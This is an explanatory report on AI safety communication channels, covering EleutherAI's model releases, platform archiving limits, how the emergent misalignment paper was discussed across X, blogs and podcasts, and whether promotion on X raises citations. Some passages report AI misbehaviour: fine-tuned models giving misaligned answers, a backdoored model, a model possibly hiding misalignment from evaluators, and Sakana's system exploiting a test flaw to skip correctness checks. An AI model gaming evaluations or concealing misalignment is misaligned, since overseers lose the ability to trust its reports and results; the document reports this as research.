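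Apart Research uses a much shorter format, weekend hackathons on AI safety that anyone can join. Small teams choose a problem, work on it for two or three days, often coordinating on Discord, and submit a short report to judges. Many volunteers can manage one weekend, so fewer drop out, but a weekend is rarely long enough to check a surprising result, so Apart invites some participants to continue in longer programs. Apart Research's *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* (2026) announces a hackathon in late May followed by a part-time fellowship from June to September, run jointly with Atlas Computing. In the fellowship, small teams work under mentors on ways to prove that code written by AI does what its users intend.

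The Discord community around Robert Miles, who makes explainer videos on YouTube, wrote answers to viewers' questions. Miles's videos attracted more questions than he could answer, so members built a bot called Stampy that copied questions from the comments to the server, where volunteers drafted replies. The collection grew into AISafety.info, a public site with hundreds of short answers to common questions and objections, which later added a chatbot. Anyone could write a draft, and editors, some of them paid, revised it. Newcomers are easier to use for this work than for research, because an experienced editor can check a 300-word answer in minutes, while checking an experiment may mean running it again.

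### When do groups choose Slack?

Slack suits groups that want to know who their members are. Many companies and universities already use it for work, and administrators usually invite people by email address. The paid version charges for each active user, which makes it expensive for an open community of thousands. On Discord, an owner can post one invite link for everybody, large servers are free, and people can take part under a pseudonym.

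Phang and colleagues contrast their server with the invite-only Slack used by BigScience, the large international collaboration behind the open language model BLOOM. But both Discord and Slack can host open or closed groups. LAION, which builds open collections of images for training, had a public Discord server and a private one, where it did much of its research until the work was ready to show. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub*, a list of resources from a research training program, recommends a Slack group called Open Source Mech Interp to people looking for collaborators.

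Researchers have good reasons to keep a project private. Phang and colleagues report that outsiders can take ideas from EleutherAI's channels and publish them without credit, and that an industry laboratory can finish the experiments sooner. They have sometimes cited their own Twitter posts as proof that they had an idea first, but they admit that this is not always enough. They decided that the benefits of working openly outweighed these risks. That choice may be easier for a hobbyist than for a doctoral student who needs a first-author paper to graduate.

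### Experts' time, and whom to believe

Every newcomer's question takes time from someone who could be doing research. Nobody seems to have measured how much, but reading 500 applications to the summer program at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks, not counting the time spent teaching participants. To limit this burden, EleutherAI asks learners to mostly observe and lets one lead write down the reading list once for everyone.

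Newcomers have the opposite problem, because they can't easily tell which answers to trust. Many early EleutherAI members used pseudonyms, and the server still makes little visible distinction between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators. Messages don't have forum-style votes to show what experienced readers think of them. A regular would know which parts of a conversation were serious, but one member quoted in the anniversary post was startled to find people discussing a benchmark result and then bantering just as happily about AI taking the Earth apart.

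Phang and colleagues answer with a principle from open-source software, that if enough people look at the code, they will find the bugs. This is fairly convincing for code, since anyone can run it and often see when the result is wrong. It is much weaker for a claim about how dangerous a future model will be, because nobody on the server can run that model. An error in such a claim may go uncorrected for as long as the person making it sounds confident and the people who know better are too busy to respond.

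### Does open release speed up dangerous AI?

The most serious objection to the volunteers' work is that a public language model helps people who want to misuse it or build stronger models, as well as people who study its risks. Leahy had earlier reproduced GPT-2 on his own, but people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, persuaded him not to release it because doing so would set a bad precedent. The following year he helped start a project to build a public copy of GPT-3.

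EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends that decision. It argues that some safety research, especially on how models work internally, requires access to the weights, and that researchers should do it while models are still too weak to be catastrophic. It adds that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that making a known design larger was enough to produce such a model. Well-funded groups could then build their own, and several had. It also argues that society needs real defenses against machine-written propaganda, and that hiding the models would only delay work on those defenses.

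The 99% is a guess. EleutherAI argues that withholding the weights would hold back many safety researchers, who can't afford to train their own model, but not the top 1% of dangerous actors, who can and whom it expects to do nearly all the harm. The case for release therefore depends on poorly funded attackers doing very little harm. That was plausible for the propaganda that worried people about GPT-3. It is less plausible for biological weapons, and *Deep Ignorance* was partly an attempt to stop attackers with few resources.

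EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. But its largest model had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. The post also lists copies made by companies and state-backed laboratories, which are better evidence.

The dispute continued on LessWrong after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. In *How harmful are improvements in AI*, Hobbhahn and Räuker used EleutherAI as an example of how safety work might accidentally accelerate AI. A commenter replied on EleutherAI's behalf that its models were too far behind the best ones to add much to capabilities, while alignment research that would work on advanced AI probably required access to large models. The response was that the model would indeed help safety research, but that access which helps researchers who care about safety also helps those who don't.

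Being behind the frontier is a good defense for an open laboratory's models, but a weaker one for its training code, datasets and tricks for making training cheaper, because a company at the frontier can use all of these. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told the US Senate in a written statement that open-source researchers had always been the "core innovation engine" of AI, and mentioned improvements in training efficiency among their achievements. If she is right, their work has probably sped up AI as well as safety research. Nobody in the dispute had a way to compare the two effects. EleutherAI's figure of more than 100 million model downloads can't settle the comparison, because it doesn't separate safety researchers from everyone else.

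EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay private. It wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so the example gives little help in deciding whether to release any model that a laboratory is likely to train soon.

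## Can what is said on X, Discord and Slack be found again?

X, Discord and Slack each limit what outsiders can read, search, link to and keep, and in 2026 X blocked one of the main ways around its limits. Anyone can download EleutherAI's models, for example, but finding the conversations behind them requires joining the group's server and searching there.

### Reading X without an account

A person without an account can still open a public X profile at its web address, but TechTactician's *How To Browse X Without An Account (3 Methods For 2026)* reports that they see only a selection of posts, can't sort them by date, and are soon asked to log in. Replies and quote posts don't appear. This source is a how-to blog, and X often changes such details. Google can find some posts, but only those it has already indexed.

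The most serious limit may be that people without an X account can't see replies. When the LessWrong commenter replies to people on X to "correct the record", someone without an account who follows a citation to the original post sees the false claim but not the correction.

For years, people usually got around X's login requirement with Nitter, an open-source program that fetched public posts and showed them to anyone. X broke Nitter in January 2024 by ending guest browsing, and its developer revived it a year later (Clubic, *Elon Musk veut la peau de Nitter, l'alternative gratuite à X*). On 24 August 2026, X sent legal letters demanding that Nitter and the sites running it close permanently. Nitter and XCancel, one of those sites, went offline, returned briefly, and had closed again by mid-September (Washenko, 2026, *X-viewing services Nitter and XCancel shut down after threats of legal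 action*).

The person who asked LessWrong for mirrored posts had been reading X through XCancel, and would have needed another way to read it after XCancel closed.

Old links to posts through Nitter and XCancel broke too. mobiFlip's *X geht gegen Nitter und XCancel vor* notes that website owners now have to point those links at X itself. That is tedious but possible, although readers without accounts are then asked to log in. If the author has deleted or locked the post, changing the link won't help.

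### Collecting posts from X

Researchers studying a debate usually collect thousands of posts with software, through an interface called an API. In July 2026, X charged half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile or entry in a list of followers. By late November, X capped its ordinary plan at 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000 at the July price. Small studies have become cheaper. According to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), the only plans used to cost $200 and $5,000, whereas 10,000 posts now cost $50.

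The map of about 740 AI accounts described earlier used some 400,000 posts, which would cost $2,000 to collect from X. Finding out whom those accounts follow could cost up to $7,400 if each followed 1,000 others (an invented figure), because the lists would have 740,000 entries. X charges only once for an item requested twice on the same day, so overlapping lists might reduce the bill. A funded research group can afford this, but a student checking its results may not be able to.

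Old posts on X are harder to get. Xpoz's *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026) reports that ordinary searches go back only seven days, and that searching the full archive requires special approval or a contract starting at $42,000 a month. Xpoz sells a rival service, so it has a reason to make X look expensive. If the seven-day limit is right, someone without full-archive access who wants to study the reaction to a paper has to start collecting posts within a week of its release.

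The cheap alternative is scraping, or having a program copy pages from the website. X's terms prohibit this without written permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use and Anti-Scraping Restriction*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, criticized a clause X added in November 2024 that charges $15,000 to anyone who breaks the terms to access more than a million posts in 24 hours. That is three times what the same posts would cost today. The terms in force since 9 October 2026 keep a penalty at that rate. A project the size of the 740-account map would fall below the threshold, but scraping for it would still break the terms.

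Some researchers can also request public data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to share it with researchers who are independent of commercial interests and need it to study systemic risks in the EU (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. The Commission had found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. They also describe how the group Democracy Reporting International won access by going to court in Berlin.

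In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problem. Under the plan, X has six months to introduce free access, faster decisions, and terms that explicitly let eligible researchers scrape public data. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* reports that the EU's own advisory board called the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement". Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last*, cites a public tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had obtained direct access. He argues that the only real test is to apply and see what happens. The US government has joined Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

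Even if X keeps its promises, the route may not suit AI safety research well. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, which probably excludes staff at frontier labs. A study of AI-written election propaganda would easily fit the law's purpose, but a study of how researchers argue about takeover risk would be harder to justify in an application.

### Discord and Slack

A search engine can't read a Discord server the way it reads a forum. In *Surface Discord channels in search*, a request on a search engine's feedback site, one user explains that indexing a server would require a special bot, which the server's owner would have to invite. Anyone who found a message that way would still need a Discord account and would have to join the server to read the rest.

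Only members can read a Discord server, unless it is listed in Discovery, Discord's public directory, in which case users can read its public messages before joining. In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) found 31,673 servers listed there in November 2024. Each had at least 1,000 members, so a reading group of forty people would not be listed. They collected messages from as far back as 2015, which shows that old conversations can survive on Discord for years, but it is difficult to know which server to look in.

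Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces* sets out the rules for its free plan, which took effect on 26 August 2024. Members can see only the last 90 days of messages. Slack hides older messages but keeps them until they are a year old, in case the group starts paying, and may then delete them permanently. If someone posted an explanation of a failed experiment on 1 March 2026, other members could read it until the end of May, and Slack could delete it from March 2027.

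Groups can avoid this by paying or by exporting their messages in time. Many will do neither until somebody needs an old message. The interpretability Slack group that MATS recommends to newcomers faces this problem if it uses the free plan.

### Citation, credit and repeated arguments

Most readers can't open a link to a Discord message, so they have to trust that the author quoted it accurately. That may be acceptable for an anecdote, but a quotation most readers can't check is a poor basis for a claim that others will rely on.

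Credit for an idea depends on proving when somebody had it. Members of EleutherAI have cited their own posts on X to do this. X is the easiest of the three platforms to use as evidence because its posts have public dates. Discord messages are also dated, but only people with access to the channel can check them. Slack's free plan is the worst, because messages may be gone after a year, and a dispute may begin only when a rival paper appears.

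People also repeat arguments when they can't find the earlier ones. *Publicly Indexed Chat Logs*, a user's request on Discord's support site, gives a simple example. Bob asks a question about some software on Discord and Alice answers it. Mariana later has the same problem, searches the web and finds nothing, so Alice or somebody else has to answer again. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens in AI safety, though AISafety.info's collection of common questions suggests that newcomers ask the same questions repeatedly.

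### Ways to keep a record

The simplest remedy is to cross-post. The technology writer Molly White puts her short posts on her own website, which then sends them to X, Bluesky and Mastodon, so her archive doesn't depend on any of them. But X charges 20 cents for an automated post with a link and 1.5 cents for one without, though posting by hand avoids the charge. Ten automated posts a day would cost $730 a year with links and about $55 without. Cross-posting also saves only the author's side of a debate, while other people's objections stay where they posted them.

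For anything others might cite, it is better to write a forum post first and link to it from a thread on X. Readers of the thread can then find a version to cite, along with any objections to it. This takes more work, and the link may reduce the thread's reach. But some of Yudkowsky's longer X posts are also LessWrong articles, and readers without accounts could still read those after XCancel closed.

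A member of a chat server can write a public summary of a discussion. One participant in the LessWrong thread wanted something similar for X, a weekly digest of everyone's posts rather than a copy of each one. A summary is much quicker to read than the raw messages, and it can name the people who had the ideas. But it depends on the summarizer's judgement and loses the exact wording, so the summarizer should let participants check it before publishing it.

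Answer Overflow publishes messages from channels that a server's owner chooses, so that Google and other search engines can find them, and adds new messages about once a day. It starts with the oldest messages in a channel, so an owner who turns it on for an existing channel should first ask the people who wrote there. It would be fairer to open a new channel that everyone knows is public.

Feeds such as AI Safety Feed help people find new writing across forums, newsletters and X. They are less useful as archives, because their links stop working when the posts disappear.

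In 2022 Kirchner and colleagues released a dataset alongside their paper *Researching Alignment Research*. It preserves the text of newsletters, transcripts of talks and interviews, papers and forum posts, so researchers could analyze informal work together with formal publications. The volunteers behind AISafety.info have since built on it with their Alignment Research Dataset, which the site's chatbot uses. Both datasets collect fairly finished writing and speech, so they do little to preserve arguments in chat channels.

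The Discord dataset from Aquino and colleagues contains more than 2 billion messages from 3,167 servers. These are a random tenth of the servers in the directory, so any listed AI safety server had about a one in ten chance of being included. Researchers could use the dataset to study how quickly people reply or how moderators behave, but not to establish who thought of an idea first, because it replaces usernames with pseudonyms to protect people's privacy.

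### Reasons to let messages disappear

Many of the people in that dataset probably didn't expect to be in it. When a programmer on Hacker News announced a searchable archive of public Discord servers, a commenter in *Show HN* objected that even on open servers, most people don't write expecting someone to archive their words forever. Pseudonyms offer only limited protection, and Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee anonymity when messages contain so much context.

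The objection matters for research because people behave differently when they expect to be quoted. EleutherAI's informal server and Shah's private edition both let researchers make remarks they would not have published. If such remarks were permanently searchable, some people would phrase them more carefully, and others would stop making them. A junior researcher who suspects a senior one has made a mistake has particular reason to test the idea quietly first. Slack's free plan lets owners delete everything after 90 days, according to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*, and a group might reasonably choose this for a channel of rough ideas.

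Some information should not spread. Suppose a volunteer finds a prompt that makes a public model give usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The volunteer should tell the developer and perhaps a few people who can check the finding, but a permanent public record of the prompt would do harm. An open Discord server is also a bad place for it, because an attacker could join and copy the message, even though a researcher using a search engine would never find it. Keeping the prompt safe requires a small group whose members know one another, though any of them could still take a screenshot.

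The argument for letting posts disappear is weakest for forecasts. Much of the AI safety debate is about what will happen in the next few years, and readers need old predictions to judge whose new ones to trust. A forecaster who can delete wrong predictions will look better than one who leaves them up. Rough guesses can stay in a temporary channel, but anyone who wants credit for a prediction should post it with a date and a probability, in a place where strangers can still read it when that date arrives.

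## Does speed come at the cost of depth?

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and six colleagues released their paper about it on 25 February 2025 and announced it in a thread on X. Willison (2025) quoted the abstract on his blog the same day, and Mowshowitz wrote about the paper that week. On 6 June, Owain Evans, the paper's last author, discussed it for about an hour on AXRP. All four accounts cover the same experiments, so comparing them is a fair way to see what each channel keeps, drops and adds.

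### One result in four channels

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user who seemed to be a beginner asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and no warning. They then asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to code. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes picked leading Nazis. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested a dangerous dose of sleeping pills. The model gave misaligned answers like these 6% of the time on questions the researchers had chosen in advance, and 20% of the time on a smaller set they picked because the effect was strong there. The original GPT-4o gave essentially none in thousands of attempts.

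The team also ran several controls. They trained one model on secure code, with almost the same user requests, and another on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. They trained a third, "jailbroken" model to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. They gave a fourth a backdoor by training it to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. In a separate experiment, they trained a model only on sequences of numbers, many with sinister associations, such as 666.

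The paper's abstract covers three of the controls in about 220 words, and in it the authors acknowledge that they lack a full explanation. The table compares the abstract with Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* and Filan's (2025) AXRP interview.

| Control or limit | Abstract | Mowshowitz's post | Filan's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Not described | No misalignment | Misaligned answers about 1–2% of the time |
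| Insecure code requested for a class | Prevents the effect | Prevents the effect | Mentioned in passing |
| Jailbroken model | Behaves differently | No misalignment | Slightly misaligned |
| Backdoor | Misaligned only with the trigger | Same | Same, and a bit worse with the trigger than the ordinary insecure-code model |
| How often the effect appears | Inconsistently, with no figure | Far from always, and about 50% for one kind of answer | 6% on the advance questions, 20% on the selected ones |
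| Training on numbers | Not mentioned | Some misalignment | Shown only when questions and answers resembled the training data |
| Test of deception | Not mentioned | Too sensitive to worry about the secure-code result | Made quickly, with prompts hinting that lying might be acceptable |

The numbers experiment lost the most detail as people passed it along. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote on X that training on "evil numbers" was apparently enough to "completely flip" GPT-4o's alignment. Mowshowitz reprinted this near the top of his post, then wrote further down that such training produces "some misalignment". Only AXRP listeners would learn that the team had not managed to show the effect unless the questions and answers had a similar form to the number sequences. Evans certainly knew this in February, but he left it out when he wrote in a reply on X that the team also saw the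 misalignment when training on numbers alone. The omission mattered a little, because Mowshowitz used the numbers result as evidence against one explanation of the whole effect.

The thread also included a survey that helped readers judge the result. Before releasing the paper, the team had asked researchers to rate how surprising a long list of possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler. So when people on X replied that the result was obvious, Evans could point to ratings made without hindsight. One of the people who had replied conceded that he must disagree with those researchers.

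Mowshowitz's post appeared within days and runs to about 38,000 characters, or perhaps 6,000 words, so a fast response can be very long. The most useful X posts he reprints offer explanations of the effect. Colin Fraser suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid dangerous advice, and that training it to write insecure code had reversed its other lessons too. Mowshowitz thought the model had instead learned to do whatever people regard as wrong, including things OpenAI had never needed to forbid. Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether it had adopted the most obvious character that would write such code, or had inverted its old character.

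Fraser also proposed testing his idea by repeating the experiment on a model that had not yet been through this later stage of training. Mowshowitz made the same test his top priority. Evans reported in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* on 23 April, eight weeks after the paper, that the effect does appear in models before they are trained on human preferences, which counts against Fraser's explanation. The team may well have planned the test anyway, but people discussing the paper on X had identified a good experiment within days.

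### What three months added

The AXRP interview came out 101 days after the paper, and its best contribution is a possible explanation for the paper's results. Evans told Filan that the original model gives malicious code a low probability, so training has to raise that probability. One way to do this is to make the assistant's whole character more malicious. But once the model nearly always writes insecure code, it has little more to learn from the examples, so its character stops changing partway. This would explain why most answers stay normal. It also fits the findings that bad answers are more common when a question resembles the training data, and that repeating the training data several times barely changed the rate, though the team tried that only once.

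Evans also warned against reading 6% or 20% as a measure of how misaligned the model is. The questions were neutral, and a malicious system could answer them politely to avoid detection. He had not tested whether a model that gave misaligned answers would also take harmful actions. These serious limits would have been hard to fit into a short thread.

Listeners who wanted exact figures, though, were better off reading X. Evans recalled that a newer model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers much more often, perhaps 60% of the time instead of 20%, but he had forgotten the exact number. At the time of the recording, the only written account was a thread on X.

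The interview also omitted some qualifications that had appeared in the faster channels. Yudkowsky had written on X that the result was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought that if a model's good qualities are tangled together, people might be able to push AI further before it turned on them. He called this extremely speculative, warned that somebody might find a bug within a week, and did not think it would change the eventual outcome with superintelligence. Filan described the reaction of Yudkowsky and others as "really amazing news" and did not mention these hedges. Mowshowitz's February post had included them, because he reprinted Yudkowsky's comments at length.

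Evans's reply to the optimists benefited from the extra time. He pointed out that researchers could probably have found the effect years earlier in the original GPT-4, and that a subtler version might be hard to detect. He was also wary of assuming that a little training in good behavior would spread as neatly.

Slower accounts continued to appear. For an article that August, Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed outside researchers, including Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, who saw some benefit in the models' fragility because it reveals which ideas they group together. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes new training data that made small models give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before. A version of the original paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 (Kwon, *Emergent Misalignment*), almost eleven months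 after the preprint, and researchers had been building on the work for most of that time. When Qureshi (2026) interviewed Evans again for 80,000 Hours that summer, they were still discussing whether good behavior might spread too.

The slowest accounts were not always the most careful. Evans needed an hour to explain his mechanism, and readers needed the paper for the controls, but the accounts that copied the original wording best preserved its hedges.

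### Should researchers stay off X?

In June 2024, the LessWrong user Bird Concept published *Two easy things that maybe Just Work to improve AI discourse*, which received 35 comments and a score of 191. In a comment, Trazzi, whose clips featured in the argument over viewer-minutes, summarized the proposal as having LessWrong readers open accounts on X, answer bad arguments there, and occasionally contribute to Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to posts.

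The main objection came from a commenter, apparently Nate Showell, who argued that nobody should use X at all. The commenter said that X draws people into a fast loop of seeking approval, and that regular readers start to think the way people post. Their thoughts become short, vague, reactive and more concerned with status, and they begin to treat disagreements as fights between factions. Because alignment researchers need to think well more than almost anyone, the commenter thought the damage to them would outweigh any influence they gained.

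Bird Concept answered that few of the post's readers were alignment researchers, and that many of the others already spent idle time on X or something like it. Showell replied that he worried more about damage to habits of thought than about time, and that he expected the same damage in people who did other work.

Another commenter asked about people who think and write elsewhere and use X only to post the result. The reply was that this would be less harmful because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth. That greatly narrows the disagreement, since both sides could accept a researcher who posts a link to a finished article and logs off. But Bird Concept's proposal depended on replying. People new to X have hardly any followers, and a reply under a popular post reaches readers who would never see their own posts. A researcher who only posts finished work gives up most of that audience, unless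 they are already well known.

The case for taking part also depends on whether the debate on X matters and whether outsiders can improve it. Bird Concept thought that influential people were following it, and that an average LessWrong user could easily answer the arguments that most needed a response. One commenter, who had blocked X for much of the previous two years, disagreed that outsiders could improve the debate. When he did visit, he often found people he respected arguing against positions that didn't interest them, with opponents who seemed to have chosen sides for political reasons.

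Trazzi estimated that if 100 people each spent ten minutes a day on X, they would use more than 16 hours of work time daily. He guessed that they could add about ten comments to a viral post that already had 100, and one or two to less popular posts. He doubted that readers who had already picked a side would change their minds, but he still thought the idea was worth trying.

Bird Concept suggested an experiment in which 30 people would each write ten comments and like ten others, then see whether this seemed to make a difference. At least three people volunteered. Even with all 30, the experiment would have produced only 300 comments and had no comparison group, so an impression that the debate had improved would have been weak evidence.

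### What experiments on the feed can and can't settle

Several experiments are relevant to Showell's description of X. Smitha Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranking in February 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. About 800 users installed a browser extension that collected the top tweets from their ranked feed and the latest tweets from accounts they followed, then rated both sets. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets in the ranked feed.

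This supports part of the objection, because ranking made people's feeds angrier and more factional than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. But more than half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were angry too, so switching off the ranking would remove only a small part of the anger.

In another 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users run a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to look for posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the opposing party, and moved those posts down the feed for some users and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, but ten days is short compared with years of daily use.

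In the seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which found a modest rise in engagement, users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one also became somewhat more conservative on several questions. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the accounts that ranking had led them to. A researcher who switches to "Following" to escape the ranked feed may also need to prune the list of accounts they follow.

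All three studies measured political content, feelings or opinions, not how well people reasoned. A researcher could feel angrier at the other party and still find the flaw in a proof. The experiments also changed only what people read, while much of Showell's worry is about the reward from posting and getting replies. Someone with a calm feed can still check their reply for new likes every few minutes.

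Testing the objection properly would take an experiment on researchers. Experimenters could pay half of a group of volunteers to leave X for three months, then give everyone unfamiliar papers with planted errors. Markers who don't know which volunteers left should count the errors each one finds. There may be too few willing alignment researchers to detect a small effect, but machine learning students would be a reasonable substitute. Until someone does this, both Showell's claim about habits of thought and the claim that careful users are safe rest on personal observation.

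### Finding errors within days

Fast public discussion can also make a paper's readers better informed than the paper alone would. In February 2025, five days before the emergent misalignment paper, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a GPU. Sakana claimed in its paper that these kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones.

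People on X ran the published code and soon found problems. One user reported that a kernel claimed to be far faster than the ordinary version was about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a bug in the code and noted that Sakana's own benchmarks had given wildly different results when run twice, which should have been a warning. By 21 February, TechCrunch was reporting that Sakana had admitted the error. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation software that let it skip the check for correct answers, and Sakana promised to revise the paper.

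Journal review would have taken months, and reviewers often don't run the code. Here the check was quick because the code was public, the claim was easy to test, and a hundredfold speedup was surprising enough to attract experts. The check also improved people's understanding of the result. A paper about fast kernels became a well-documented example of an AI system exploiting its test, a problem that safety researchers study.

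The emergent misalignment team had likewise put its code and training data online, and Yudkowsky's remark about a possible bug shows that he expected people to look for one. But running the code can only confirm that a model gives the reported answers, not whether "misaligned" describes them well or what they imply about more capable systems, which were the questions people on X argued about most.

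A lack of objections on X is also poor evidence that a paper is right. Many papers get no attention there, and an error in a less striking figure may interest nobody. Someone could test how reliable this kind of review is by sampling AI preprints whose authors later corrected them and looking up when and where the first public objection appeared. People remember fast cases like Sakana's, which would be one of the fastest in that sample.

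## Does promotion on social media change which papers are read and cited?

In almost every scientific field where researchers have checked, papers that get more posts on X also get more citations. Posts may bring in readers who later cite the paper, or interesting papers may attract both posts and citations and would have been cited just as often without the posts. A large study of AI papers points to the first explanation, while an experiment in biology gives more support to the second.

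### Papers shared by AK and Komatsuzaki

*Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024), first released as "Tweets to Citations", looked for accounts with large audiences that regularly share other people's new preprints. Only two qualified, AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers, or about five a day, and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. They shared half of these papers within a day of release.

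The researchers then looked for a similar paper that neither account had shared, to serve as a partner for each shared one. They matched on nine variables:

- the year, the conference or journal, and whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
- the total citations and h-index of the first author, and the highest values of each among all the authors (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each)
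- the topic, which software judged from the title and abstract

They matched 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared with comparison papers. AK's had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches, and Komatsuzaki's had 31, compared with 12. The abstract describes this as "2-3 times higher", which overstates AK's ratio of 1.7.

Matching can only account for measured differences. Two papers may have the same venue, topic and kind of authors, but one of them has a surprising result or a tool that other teams can use immediately. A curator who reads new preprints every day may well notice this and share that paper. That paper would probably have been cited more anyway, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AK's sharing from AK's ability to pick papers that will be cited. Weissburg and colleagues also lacked the data to match on institution, so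 a paper from Google could be paired with one from a little-known university.

They tried to correct for unmeasured quality by using conference review scores, which they assumed AK's posts did not affect. Any advantage shared papers had in review scores should therefore reflect quality, so they subtracted it from the citation gap. Suppose 60% of shared papers and 42% of their partners are in the more-cited half of the sample, a gap of 18 points. If 53% and 48% are in the higher-scored half, a gap of 5 points, the estimated effect of sharing is 13 points. The actual citation gap was 19 points before the correction. It was smaller afterwards but still statistically significant.

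The correction works only if whatever attracts AK to a paper affects reviewers and later citations equally. That's doubtful, because reviewers might give a mediocre score to a dataset that hundreds of teams go on to use. Scores were also available for only 939 of the 7,222 distinct pairs.

### An experiment with random assignment

In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by selecting the papers to promote at random, so the tweeted articles had no systematic advantage in quality. Eleven life scientists who were popular on Twitter each chose a journal in their field. About once a month, a coordinator drew five recent articles at random from each journal and told the scientist to tweet about one and ignore the other four. After ten rounds there were 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls.

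| Average after three years | Tweeted | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altmetric score | 23.0 | 12.7 | +81% |
| Tweets about the article | 24.0 | 11.7 | +105% |
| Citations in Web of Science | 8.6 | 8.0 | +7% |
| Citations in Google Scholar | 13.4 | 12.0 | +12% |

The Altmetric score combines attention from news, blogs and social media, but tweets usually dominate it, so the first two rows largely measure the same thing. In the five journals with download data, people downloaded tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. After that the difference became erratic. The tweets clearly increased downloads and may have increased reading. Neither citation difference was statistically significant.

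Branch and colleagues concluded that discussing science on social media probably doesn't increase citations. But they also calculated that, if the small differences they found were real, they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles to detect the difference in Google Scholar and 770 for Web of Science. A rough range calculated from their p-value for Google Scholar runs from a tenth fewer citations to a third more. The experiment therefore makes a very large effect unlikely in these journals, but a modest one is still quite possible.

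Other randomized trials also found little effect. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, a journal's account posted once about each of 89 articles and did not post about 88 others. After two years, the promoted articles had slightly fewer citations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They had no more visits or downloads. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports higher Altmetric scores in a trial of 162 articles but no significant difference in citations. According to Branch and colleagues, an earlier campaign for 24 headache papers, which used press releases and custom graphics as well as tweets, raised citations by 11% to 19%, depending on the database.

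### How both results can be right

The small size of the Branch experiment explains only part of the disagreement. AK's papers had about 70% more citations than their partners, well above the experiment's rough upper limit of a third. Either much of AK's advantage comes from picking good papers, or a post from AK increases citations more than a biologist's tweet does, and both explanations are plausible.

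The audiences were very different. The biologists averaged about 15,000 followers at the start, and Branch and colleagues note that accounts with more than 10,000 typically have as many followers from the general public, who rarely write papers, as from science. Weissburg and colleagues describe AK and Komatsuzaki as having many more followers than the accounts in earlier studies, and people presumably follow them to find papers. Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024) summarized the biology result as suggesting that scientists find X more useful for spreading research than for doing it, but these uses are harder to separate in AI.

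AI researchers can also cite new work much sooner. Someone who sees a preprint can cite it in their own preprint a few weeks later, and readers of the second preprint may find the first in its references. The biology articles had only about 8 to 13 citations after three years, so early attention had little chance to lead to further citations in this way.

A researcher whom Chemistry World asked about the experiment thought a single tweet was unlikely to do much, but that several people posting about a paper might do more. A post from AK may lead other people to post about the same paper, and the matched comparison would include the effect of those posts in its estimate for AK's post.

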